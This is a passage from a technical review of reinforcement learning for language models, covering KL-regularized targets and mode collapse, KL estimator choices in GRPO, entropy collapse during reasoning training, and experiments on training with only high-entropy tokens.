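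log [π⋆(y₁) / π⋆(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

With graded rewards, small differences in reward can have enormous effects on the target. At β = 0.001, described as a common setting, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another with the same reference probability is about 10⁴³ times as likely under the target. When one of two good responses has the higher reward and the other has the higher reference probability, the coefficient β determines which is more likely. In a small test problem with rewards of 0.75 and 1, the formula gives a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

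With equal rewards, only the reference ratio remains, so lowering β removes wrong responses but never evens out the right ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse if every high-reward response has high probability. This standard is stricter than preserving the reference policy's diversity, and it explains the title of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026). The paper attributes the loss of diversity to the objective itself, whatever algorithm optimizes it. The formula supports this claim for graded rewards and a small β. For pass-or-fail rewards, it shows only that the target keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among correct responses, without sharpening them.

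In their first experiment with a language model, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Over a range of values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty settled on a single answer, mostly 1, which the base model already preferred. The target keeps the base model's odds between the two answers. Unless those odds were already extreme, the runs that settled on 1 gave it a higher probability than the target does, and any that settled on 2 favored the answer that is less likely under the target.

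GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the target becomes even. From each batch, the program picks an anchor z, the response with the highest reference probability among those whose reward reaches a threshold. Every other response y above the threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β · (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

Good responses with low reference probability get exactly enough extra reward to offset it. Substituting this reward into the Gibbs formula gives every good response the same weight, π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β). Many of the MARA runs on the number task learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often.

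On open-ended tasks the gains were smaller. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on chat prompts with a reward model, averaged 4.01 functionally distinct answers per prompt before training and 3.96 after training with GRPO. With MARA it averaged 4.14 under the usual KL penalty and 4.62 with the divergence's arguments swapped, each with a standard error of about 0.25, so only the second gain is clearly more than noise. MARA scored no higher than GRPO on a measure of diversity in meaning, and lower than the untrained model. It also scored higher than GRPO on a second reward model not used in training.

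In a drug-design test, MARA found more high-scoring molecules than an established method (6,834 compared with 6,569 on one task), but they fell into fewer structurally different groups (59 compared with 67). An even distribution over responses need not be even over kinds of response. If every response of the uneven toy policy were correct, MARA's target would give method B almost no probability because it has only one wording.

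An exact bonus on sequence entropy changes the target in a similar direction. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a bonus of weight η, the target raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η) and divides the reward by β + η instead of β. If η equals β, a correct response that is three times as likely as another under the reference is only 1.7 times as likely under the target. A run with such a bonus should therefore fail the first check even at its optimum.

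### When the model cannot reach the target

Dymetman examines what happens when no setting of a model's parameters reproduces the target. With pass-or-fail rewards, the target approaches the reference policy conditioned on success as β goes to zero. This is the distribution produced by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every wrong response. It is hard to imitate because, as the factorization shows, the model would have to adjust its probabilities at each prefix according to how likely each continuation is to succeed, which requires foreseeing mistakes many tokens ahead. Dymetman cites proofs that for some reference models and simple checking programs, no model that writes one token at a time can reproduce this distribution.

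Suppose that, in the example with methods A and B, training can change how often the model chooses each method but not how reliable either one is. Choosing A with probability q then earns an average reward of 0.3 + 0.6q, and the best odds of A over B are exp(0.6/β). The best policy chooses A 77 per cent of the time at β = 0.5 and 99 per cent at β = 0.13, and the share approaches 100 per cent as β goes to zero. The policy that looked like an overshoot is then the best one available to this model, although the full Gibbs target still chooses B a quarter of the time.

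Some algorithms produce the same odds for a different reason. They build a target for each token from its advantage, which is the average reward after the token minus the average reward before it. Both averages assume that the current policy completes the response. At the choice of method, B's advantage is therefore calculated as if B would keep failing 70 per cent of the time, whereas the soft value accounts for the corrections that the target makes later. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that multiplying token targets built from advantages does not generally give the Gibbs target for whole responses, but that using optimal soft values instead does.

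In his general argument, Dymetman compares two imperfect policies. Their values of J differ by the difference in accuracy minus β times the difference in KL divergence from the reference, so the more accurate policy has the higher J once β is small enough. In one of his examples, three of five possible responses are correct. One policy is right 93 per cent of the time and keeps the correct responses in exactly the same ratios as the reference. Another is right 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on one response. The second policy has the higher J when β is below about 0.06.

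He also trained a small model with a vocabulary of three tokens and responses three tokens long. A response was correct if its last token matched its first, which the reference policy achieved about 35 per cent of the time. The trained model chose each token based only on the preceding one, so its third token could not depend directly on the first. It could still succeed every time by copying the preceding token at each step. At β = 0.2, it put 97 per cent of its probability on the three responses that repeat one token throughout, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on one of them. At the smallest β, its sequence entropy was about 0.04 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the reference policy conditioned on success.

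The same model could have come much closer to that distribution. By one measure of distance, the closest version was at 0.37 and the collapsed one at 0.67. But the version that best covered the correct responses, in the sense of KL divergence, was right only 39 per cent of the time, barely more often than the reference policy. The collapse raised accuracy to a level that this model could not have reached while keeping all nine correct responses.

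It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models, because they can see the entire prefix and represent far more complicated distributions. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. He also found a cause of collapse other than the model's inability to represent the target. When the small model could see both earlier tokens, and so could match the target exactly, gradient ascent from the reference policy still collapsed at small β. Accuracy improved so steeply at first that the model reached a narrow solution before it got near the target. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

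### Training without a KL penalty

At any positive β, the example has a single optimal policy, whose probability of A approaches 75 per cent as β shrinks. When β is zero, the objective is, as Dymetman puts it, completely flat across the policies that are always right, so they are all optimal. Which of them a run reaches depends on the starting point, the update rule and randomness in sampling.

How probability is divided among correct responses can depend heavily on the algorithm, as two update rules show. In this example, the policy chooses among three whole responses, two correct ones with probabilities 0.45 and 0.15 and a wrong one with probability 0.40. The first rule multiplies each probability by exp(ηr), where r is the reward and η is a small step size, and then normalizes. Both correct responses grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays at three to one as accuracy approaches 100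 per cent. The second rule is ordinary gradient ascent on average reward, with one adjustable score (a logit) per response. The gradient for each correct response's score is proportional to its current probability, so the more common one grows faster. By the time accuracy reaches 99 per cent, it has 94 per cent of the probability of correct responses, up from 75. This happens even with exact gradients, without any drift from sampling noise.

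*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes the policy toward collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes this push. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more. However, the two rules above maximize the same average reward, and only one narrows the policy. In this example, the narrowing comes from how the gradient acts on the model's parameters.

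Multiplying the current policy by exp(ηr) moves it to a Gibbs target with that policy as the reference and β = 1/η. Zhang's method aims for such steps, using the policy that generated the samples as the reference, so it can preserve ratios among correct responses without permanently using the original model as the reference. This holds for the whole-response version of the method, and only if each step reaches its target.

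### Penalties that follow a different gradient

A positive β in a configuration file does not guarantee that the run has the corresponding Gibbs target. Programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and the effect of β depends on which estimate they use and where it enters the calculation. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio of the trained and reference probabilities. If a program differentiates this estimate as part of the loss, the reference probability is constant and drops out. This leaves ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. As Tang and Munos point out, the term then adds only noise, however large β is.

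*A Comedy of Estimators* reports the effect in real training. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with four combinations of estimate and position:

| KL estimate | Where it enters | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Subtracted from the reward | Correct for whole responses | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Added to the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
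| GRPO's estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse in accuracy |
| GRPO's estimate | Added to the loss | Biased | Stable |

GRPO uses the last combination. At each token it pulls the policy towards the reference as the swapped divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π) would. But the prefixes come from the trained policy, and that divergence over whole responses would require prefixes from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the combined update does not match even part of the gradient of any sequence-level divergence. They also note that the pull comes entirely from a term meant to reduce noise. Doubling that term would leave the average estimate of the divergence unchanged but double the penalty's strength.

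At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate with the correct gradient than with GRPO's version, with average relative gains of 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16 and 4 per cent. These accuracy results do not establish which models came closer to the Gibbs target over whole responses.

Swapping the divergence's arguments would not by itself explain a failure of the two checks. In the one-step problem that Tang and Munos studied, the resulting optimum is still the reference probability times a factor that depends only on the reward, so the probabilities of correct responses keep the same ratios to one another, and no correct response becomes less likely. Neither is guaranteed for responses of many tokens, because the update ignores how each token changes the later prefixes. When the samples come from an older version of the policy,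 as in much large-scale training, none of the four combinations gives the exact gradient for whole responses.

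## The falling entropy curve in reasoning training

The best-known entropy curves come from Cui and colleagues, who trained without a KL penalty (β = 0), so their runs had no single target distribution to reach. They also added no entropy bonus. They trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME, which differ in how they turn rewards into advantages. In each round, they sampled eight responses to each of 512 prompts and discarded the prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong.

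In every run, mean token entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average across 11 runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94 and 93 per cent.

### The reward-entropy law

Cui and colleagues fitted one formula to all these runs:

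R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on the held-out problems, H is mean token entropy on the training prompts, and a and b are constants fitted to each run. The researchers took the formula to mean that a model gains accuracy by losing entropy, and that its accuracy can rise no higher than b − a, which it reaches when entropy is zero. From the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, they predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 per cent in mathematics and 1.2 per cent in programming. The constants were the same for GRPO, RLOO and PRIME but changed with the training data, and they varied smoothly with model size.

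A straight line fits the averages above about as well as an exponential. If entropy falls from 0.37 nats to zero, the exponential formula predicts 76 per cent of the gain when 73 per cent of the entropy has gone, and 95 per cent when 94 per cent has gone. A straight line predicts 73 and 94 per cent. Any two quantities that change fast and then level off together will form a neat curve when plotted against each other, whether or not one limits the other. Zero entropy also does not imply any particular accuracy, since a model that always gives the same response may always be wrong.

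Cui and colleagues do not consider the law universal, because other researchers had seen different entropy patterns with other models and with training data from other policies. A direct test is to keep entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still rises. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting value of 0.37 nats. Entropy ended at 0.31 nats, compared with 0.018 under plain GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4 per cent to 45.4 per cent with the bonus and 45.0 per cent without it. The model could therefore make the whole gain while losing little entropy. Its accuracy also levelled off at nearly the same average with most of its entropy left, which is hard to explain if improvement stops because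 entropy runs out.

### Why an update lowers entropy

Cui and colleagues also explained why the curve falls, adapting a derivation by Jiacai Liu. A model computes a logit z(v) for every token v, and the token's probability π(v) is proportional to exp(z(v)). Differentiating the token entropy h with respect to one logit gives −π(v) · (log π(v) + h). Since the average of log π(v) is −h, the bracket is the amount by which a token's log-probability exceeds the average. Multiplying by the change in each logit and summing over the vocabulary gives

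Δh ≈ −Σ π(v) · (log π(v) + h) · Δz(v) = −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v))

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the next-token distribution. It is positive when the update raises the logits of likely tokens more than those of unlikely ones, and entropy then falls.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so its entropy is 0.500 nats. Raising the likely token's logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.022, and raising the unlikely token's logit by 0.1 increases it by the same amount. The formula remains fairly accurate for larger changes. If the likely token's logit rises by 1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.222, and it actually falls by 0.211.

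The second part of the argument is about how training changes the logits. If every prefix had its own logits, an ordinary policy gradient step of size η would change the logit of each token v by η · π(v) · A(v), where A(v) is the token's advantage. A natural policy gradient step, which accounts for how logits determine probabilities, would change it by η · A(v). Broadly, both algorithms lower entropy when they reinforce a good token that is already likely and raise it when they reinforce a rare one. Penalties have the opposite effects, so penalizing a rare bad token also lowers entropy. On this account, entropy keeps falling because the tokens that are already likely in a pretrained model tend to be the better ones.

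The derivation holds the prefixes fixed, so it covers only the first term of the entropy gradient. That term explained almost none of the fall in entropy in the uneven toy policy. A real network also shares its parameters across all prefixes, so an update after one prefix changes the logits after others.

### What clipping does to the curve

GRPO usually samples only one token after a given prefix and uses the whole response's normalized reward as that token's advantage. It does not compute advantages for the other tokens in the vocabulary. Jin and colleagues show that, for an advantage A, the sampled token's logit changes in proportion to (1 − π) · A, where π is that token's probability, and the logit of every other token v changes in proportion to −π(v) · A.

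When two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and the advantage is 1, reinforcing the likely token lowers entropy by 0.089 times the step size, and reinforcing the rare one raises it by 0.355 times the step size. The model samples the likely token four times as often, so the two effects cancel on average. For any next-token distribution, small updates leave the expected entropy unchanged if the advantage does not depend on which token the model sampled.

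Jin and colleagues attribute entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, because a model samples likely tokens more often and so reinforces them more often. In their experiments, training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages left entropy at 0.015 nats, while training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages left it at 0.884. But frequent sampling can't alone explain the collapse, because each rare token has a larger effect when sampled, which offsets its rarity. Entropy may still fall because likely tokens are right more often, because the steps are too large for the approximation, or because the algorithm discards some of the updates.

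GRPO makes several updates from one batch, and it stops reinforcing or penalizing a token once that token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling, typically by 20 per cent. In the two-token example, the log-probability of a sampled rare token changes 16 times as fast as that of a sampled likely one, so rare tokens reach the limit first. The upper limit therefore blocks reinforcement of rare tokens, which would have raised entropy, and the lower limit blocks penalties on them, which would have lowered it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed that, in mathematics training, removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it.

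The effect of one sampled token on entropy therefore depends on its advantage, its probability, how the remaining probability is spread over other tokens, and whether the algorithm clips the update. Jin and colleagues varied the limits with four updates per batch:

| Clipping limits | Final mean token entropy (nats) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in both directions | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| Upper limit raised to 28% | 0.539 | 44.0 |
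| Lower limit widened to 28% | 0.016 | 43.9 |
| Lower limit narrowed to 12% | 0.047 | 42.2 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 |

Final entropy differs by a factor of 34 between these runs, but average accuracy differs by less than three points. Final entropy also depends on the number of updates per batch. With standard clipping and one update per batch, entropy ended at 0.118 nats, more than six times as high as with four updates, and accuracy was 44.1 per cent. A low final entropy may therefore reflect the run's settings more than what the model has learned.

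### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues first tried the standard remedies. A small entropy bonus had little effect, and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate bonus kept entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over the other runs. A KL penalty towards the reference policy also kept entropy steady but reduced accuracy.

They then aimed at individual tokens. Each sampled token gets a score, the product of two differences: its log-probability minus the batch average, and its advantage minus the batch average. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02 per cent of tokens averaged 5.65. Their two methods limit the updates from such tokens:

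- Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens with scores between 1 and 5, amounting to 0.02 per cent of the batch, and removes them from the gradient.
- KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest scores (0.2 per cent of the batch for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.02 per cent for the 32-billion one) and penalizes changes in their probabilities. The penalty measures change from the policy that generated the batch, not from the original model, so it does not give the run a fixed Gibbs target.

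The highest scores must belong mostly to rare tokens in wrong responses, whose advantage and log-probability are both below the batch average, although high-scoring tokens are usually described as likely ones with a high advantage. With eight responses per prompt, an advantage cannot exceed about 2.6. A likely token's log-probability is at most zero, so it can exceed the batch average by no more than the average surprisal. Such a token could therefore score 5.65 only if the average surprisal were above 2 nats, and Jin and colleagues measured a starting entropy of only 0.37 in a related model.

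Measurements by Yu and colleagues fit this. In wrong responses, the top 1 per cent of tokens accounted for 70 to 93 per cent of the positive covariance, compared with 5 to 13 per cent in correct responses. These ranges exclude one failed run and one training method that produced many tied scores. The percentages show how concentrated the positive covariance is within each group, but not which group has more of it.

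Cui and colleagues compared both methods with plain GRPO and with GRPO with the higher upper limit of 28 per cent. AIME is a US mathematics contest for secondary-school students. The last column is the simple mean of the seven benchmark scores, which differs from the published average by up to 1.3 points.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Published average | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
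| 7B, GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 38.6 | 39.1 |
| 7B, higher upper limit | 18.1 | 11.5 | 38.8 | 39.8 |
| 7B, Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| 7B, KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| 32B, GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| 32B, higher upper limit | 35.6 | 22.3 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| 32B, Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| 32B, KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

Both methods beat plain GRPO on both averages, by much more in the larger model. Once entropy had levelled off in the plain GRPO run, it was more than ten times as high with KL-Cov, and responses grew longer with KL-Cov. But Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the entropy level they imposed and accuracy, so they left open whether an ideal level exists.

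Jin and colleagues tested whether it matters which tokens Clip-Cov removes from the gradient. Their control removed the same share of tokens, but picked them at random from those with positive advantages. In this model, selecting tokens by covariance, as Clip-Cov does, kept entropy higher than random selection did (0.209 nats compared with 0.058). Average accuracy was nearly the same (45.0 and 44.9 per cent) and close to that of plain GRPO.

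Clip-Cov can also fail to prevent a breakdown. In the run that Yu and colleagues excluded, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with Clip-Cov, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps. Its responses ran to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. When every response in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the group provides no learning signal for GRPO. Most updates around the breakdown had no differences in reward and no tokens in Clip-Cov's range.

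### Testing the covariance account

In the abstract of their paper, Cui and colleagues report that the covariance and the changes in entropy "matched exactly". Later tests gave very different results:

| Test | What the covariance compares | Change in logits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Whole responses to one prompt | Inferred from advantages | Curves of similar shape |
| Jin and colleagues | Sampled tokens | Inferred from advantages | Generally weak rank correlations |
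| Yu and colleagues | All tokens in the vocabulary | Measured between checkpoints | Correct direction in 42 of 44 cases |

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch and treated each whole response as a single action. The theorem then concerns sequence entropy, but they divided each response's log-probability by its length and compared the result with mean token entropy. Both curves started high and then settled, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easier prompts, as one would expect if likely responses are more often correct on those prompts. This supports the general idea, but two curves that decline together are weak evidence for an exact formula.

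Using token log-probabilities, Jin and colleagues compared the covariance with the change in entropy during training in five settings. They tried the versions of the covariance for both ordinary and natural policy gradient. All the curves fluctuated, and the correlations were generally small. They suspect the optimizer is the reason, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and their runs used AdamW. AdamW rescales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients and carries over part of earlier updates, so the logits may change by quite different amounts than the theory assumes.

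Pooling tokens from different positions may also contribute. A covariance over a batch of sampled tokens, like the score in Clip-Cov, has two parts. The first is the average covariance among alternative tokens after the same prefix, which the theory describes. The second reflects differences between prefixes and is positive whenever correct responses contain more low-entropy positions than wrong ones. It can be large even if an update leaves token entropy unchanged.

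Yu and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring how the logits changed between neighbouring checkpoints and computing the covariance over the full vocabulary. They did this for 44 intervals from 11 runs. The predictions matched the measured entropy changes with an R² of 0.937 and a median error of 12.7 per cent. Predicting the size of the changes is a harder test than predicting their direction, which would be easy to guess if entropy nearly always fell. The runs came from a single model family, with one random seed.

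The results of Jin and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues are compatible because they test different steps of the argument. Yu and colleagues show that the entropy formula holds well once the logit changes are known, even over long stretches of training. Since the formula follows from calculus, it could fail mainly if the logit changes were large or the prefixes shifted. Jin and colleagues find that advantages alone predict the logit changes poorly in practice. The formula therefore describes well how next-token distributions sharpen, but the causal explanation that starts from the reward has much weaker support.

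### Sharpening and the range of responses

Cui and colleagues inferred a loss of exploration from the entropy curve but did not count how many different solutions their models could still produce. Jin and colleagues compared sampled responses to AIME 2024 problems at several points in four runs. They calculated the share of distinct token sequences at each length from one to five tokens and multiplied the five shares together. This measure followed mean token entropy closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, and the correlation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.89. Mean token entropy is thus a reasonable guide to variety of wording within a run. It is a less reliable guide to variety of method, because losing one of the original toy policy's two methods would barely change either measure.

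The covariance can also be close to zero while the policy narrows at a single choice. Suppose the three options from the earlier comparison of update rules are tokens after one prefix, two correct with probabilities 0.45 and 0.15 and one wrong with probability 0.40. Ordinary policy gradient again widens the gap between the two correct tokens, yet the covariance is almost zero. Moving probability from the wrong token to the two correct ones raises entropy, but the widening gap lowers it by nearly the same amount, so the entropy curve would be nearly flat at that point.

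## High-entropy tokens in Qwen3 and what training does to them

Mean token entropy averages over positions whose entropies differ widely. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025; not the *SCOPE-RL* team) computed the token entropy at more than a million individual positions in answers to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, sampled at temperature 1. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64 per cent of the positions and above 0.672 nats at only 20 per cent.

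If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.672 nats means a split of about 60 to 40. An entropy of 0.01 nats means that one token has a probability of about 99.9 per cent, so half of the tokens in the text were almost certain.

Wang and colleagues took every token that occurred more than 100 times and averaged the entropy at the positions where it appeared. The 100 tokens with the highest averages were largely words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "since" and "because", and words that introduce assumptions, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". The tokens with the lowest averages were word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. These are averages, so the same word can appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and a low-entropy position in another.

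Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they think these tokens send the reasoning in different directions. Entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens, not whether the choice among them affects the answer, so it can't establish this on its own.

### Sampling at two temperatures

Their first test of the idea used one temperature at positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another everywhere else. They varied one temperature, kept the other at 1, and measured average accuracy on the two AIME sets. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at high-entropy positions improved accuracy, while raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense.

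Part of this contrast follows from how temperature changes probabilities. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99.9 per cent and one other token has the rest. A temperature of 0.5 cuts the other token's chance from one in a thousand to one in a million, which has no noticeable effect. A temperature of 1.5 raises it to one in a hundred, so over 5,000 such positions the expected number of unlikely tokens goes from 5 to about 50, and any of them may spoil a word or a formula. A 60 to 40 split changes much less, to 69 to 31 at the lower temperature and 57 to 43 at the higher one. The damage from raising the temperature at low-entropy positions is therefore weak evidence about high-entropy positions. The loss from lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions is better evidence that this model benefits from variety there.

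### The same text before and after training

Wang and colleagues then trained the base version of Qwen3-14B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit to 28 per cent, discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, averages the loss over all tokens in a batch and penalizes overlong responses. It has no KL penalty, and they added no entropy bonus, so the run had no single Gibbs target.

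Wang and colleagues had the final trained model write 16 responses to every question in six mathematics benchmarks. They then computed next-token distributions at each position in those responses using the base model and several intermediate checkpoints. For each model, they marked the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. At the end of training, step 1,360, 86.67 per cent of the marked positions were the same as under the base model, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

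Most of the change came in two short intervals, although the paper describes it as gradual. Overlap with the base model fell from 98.70 to 93.04 per cent between steps 112 and 160, stayed there until step 800, and then fell to 87.45 per cent by step 864.

All the models score the same text, so the comparison shows changes in next-token distributions but not the effect of the different prefixes each model would generate. For the same reason, the base model's average entropy on this text is not its mean token entropy on its own responses.

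Overlap depends only on how positions rank by entropy, so it would still be 100 per cent if training halved the entropy at every position. Wang and colleagues therefore also sorted positions into 5 per cent bands by their entropy under the base model and computed the average change in each band. After training, entropy had risen most at positions where it was already high and had changed little where it was low.

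This is the opposite of the collapse that Cui and colleagues recorded, and DAPO's higher upper clipping limit is a likely reason. Wang and colleagues prefer that limit to an entropy bonus. They argue that a bonus also disturbs the low-entropy majority of tokens, whereas the tokens that the higher limit keeps in the update tend to have high entropy.

The next-token distribution at a position can change completely while its entropy stays the same. If the base model gives one token a probability of 99 per cent and the trained model gives a different token 99 per cent, the entropy is 0.056 nats both times. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, avoids this problem by measuring the divergence between the two models' distributions, again on text from the trained model. With Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO, the distributions were nearly identical at more than 83 per cent of positions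 on AIME 2024. With a more tightly constrained GRPO run, the figure was over 98 per cent.

The positions that did change under DAPO included many where the base model had been confident. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an upper limit of 28 per cent produced more changes at such positions than a limit of 20 per cent. With the lower limit, large changes occurred mainly at positions that had started with high entropy. The higher limit therefore affects some low-entropy positions, but the effect can easily be lost in an average over a band of them.

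### Training on a fifth of the tokens

In the best-known experiment in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues kept the policy gradient only for the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch and set it to zero for the rest. They trained three Qwen3 base models both this way and with ordinary DAPO, using the same mathematics problems and settings. They sampled 16 responses per test question.

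| Base model | Tokens used | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | All | 33.33 | 25.42 | 53.71 | 4,022 |
| 8B | Top fifth | 34.58 | 26.25 | 54.23 | 5,508 |
| 14B | All | 45.21 | 38.13 | 61.40 | 4,752 |
| 14B | Top fifth | 50.42 | 42.92 | 64.39 | 7,628 |
| 32B | All | 55.83 | 45.63 | 66.59 | 5,849 |
| 32B | Top fifth | 63.54 | 56.67 | 70.69 | 7,227 |

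The 8B model did about as well when trained on a fifth of the tokens as when trained on all of them, and the larger models did better with a fifth than with all. Each AIME year has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The gains at 8B were less than half a problem, and the largest gain at 32B was a little over three problems.

Responses also became 24 to 61 per cent longer, which may account for some of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues continued training the 32B model with a limit of 29,696 tokens instead of 20,480, its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.54 to 68.12.

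Training the 8B model on only the 80 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy lowered accuracy substantially. Using the top 10 or 50 per cent instead of the top 20 made little difference at 8B, but in the larger models 10 per cent was slightly worse than 20. The 32B model trained on high-entropy tokens also beat full DAPO on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, despite having trained on mathematics. Wang and colleagues also tested a model outside the Qwen family, Llama-3.1-8B, which had to imitate 10,000 correct responses from Qwen3-32B before it could learn at all. Training on the top 20 per cent again beat full DAPO, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues find the result less convincing.

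Most low-entropy tokens contribute almost nothing to the update, which helps explain why training the 8B model on only the highest-entropy fifth of tokens can match training it on all of them. By the formula from Jin and colleagues, the logit of a sampled token with a probability of 0.6 moves 400 times as far as that of a token with a probability of 0.999.

This does not explain why dropping them should help a larger model. Wang and colleagues suggest that it improves exploration, because mean token entropy stayed higher with the top 20 per cent than with the top 10, 50 or 100 per cent until accuracy began to level off. But Jin and colleagues reached similar accuracy at very different levels of entropy, so higher entropy may not be enough to improve accuracy.

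### Later tests of the rule

Three later papers compared training on high-entropy tokens with training on all tokens: *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), *Beyond Entropy* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026). *CreditFilter* and *AEM* are by different teams.

| Test | Base model | Measure | All tokens (%) | Top fifth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
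| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Average of four benchmarks | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Average of seven benchmarks | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average of seven benchmarks | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of seven benchmarks | 46.3 | 45.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 24.4 | 30.2 |
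| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 17.7 | 23.6 |

The selective-training study by Li and colleagues is mainly about attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier text. As a control, they ran the top-fifth rule using DAPO's objective without a KL penalty. They also trained a model on a random fifth of the tokens, and it averaged 33.7 per cent, only 0.7 points below full training. Matching full training with 20 per cent of the tokens is therefore poor evidence that those particular tokens are special.

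On individual benchmarks, training on high-entropy tokens did differ from training on random ones, scoring higher on MATH (74.4 per cent, compared with 70.9 for random tokens and 71.8 for all tokens) and lower on AIME (1.8 per cent, compared with 8.1 and 5.8). Wang and colleagues had found their largest gains on AIME. The two AIME results are hard to compare because the later study's scores are all very low, with responses limited to 8,192 tokens and answers checked by exact match. The studies' results do agree for low-entropy tokens. When Li and colleagues trained on the 20 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy, the model barely learned and its responses shrank to almost nothing.

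Feng and colleagues used GRPO with a KL penalty and averaged results over five random seeds. Their benchmark averages combine pass@1 and pass@4. The top-fifth rule scored below full training at all three sizes. At 7B, the whole shortfall came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the rule scored slightly higher than full training on the other six benchmarks combined. Full training did not improve the 7B model's overall average, so the comparison is a weak test at that size.

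Zhao and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' released training script and again saw gains on AIME but not on the easier MATH500. When they applied the same rule with the settings from their own DAPO run, it did worse than full training on all three benchmarks, scoring 74.1 per cent on MATH500 and 19.3 and 14.9 on the two AIME sets.

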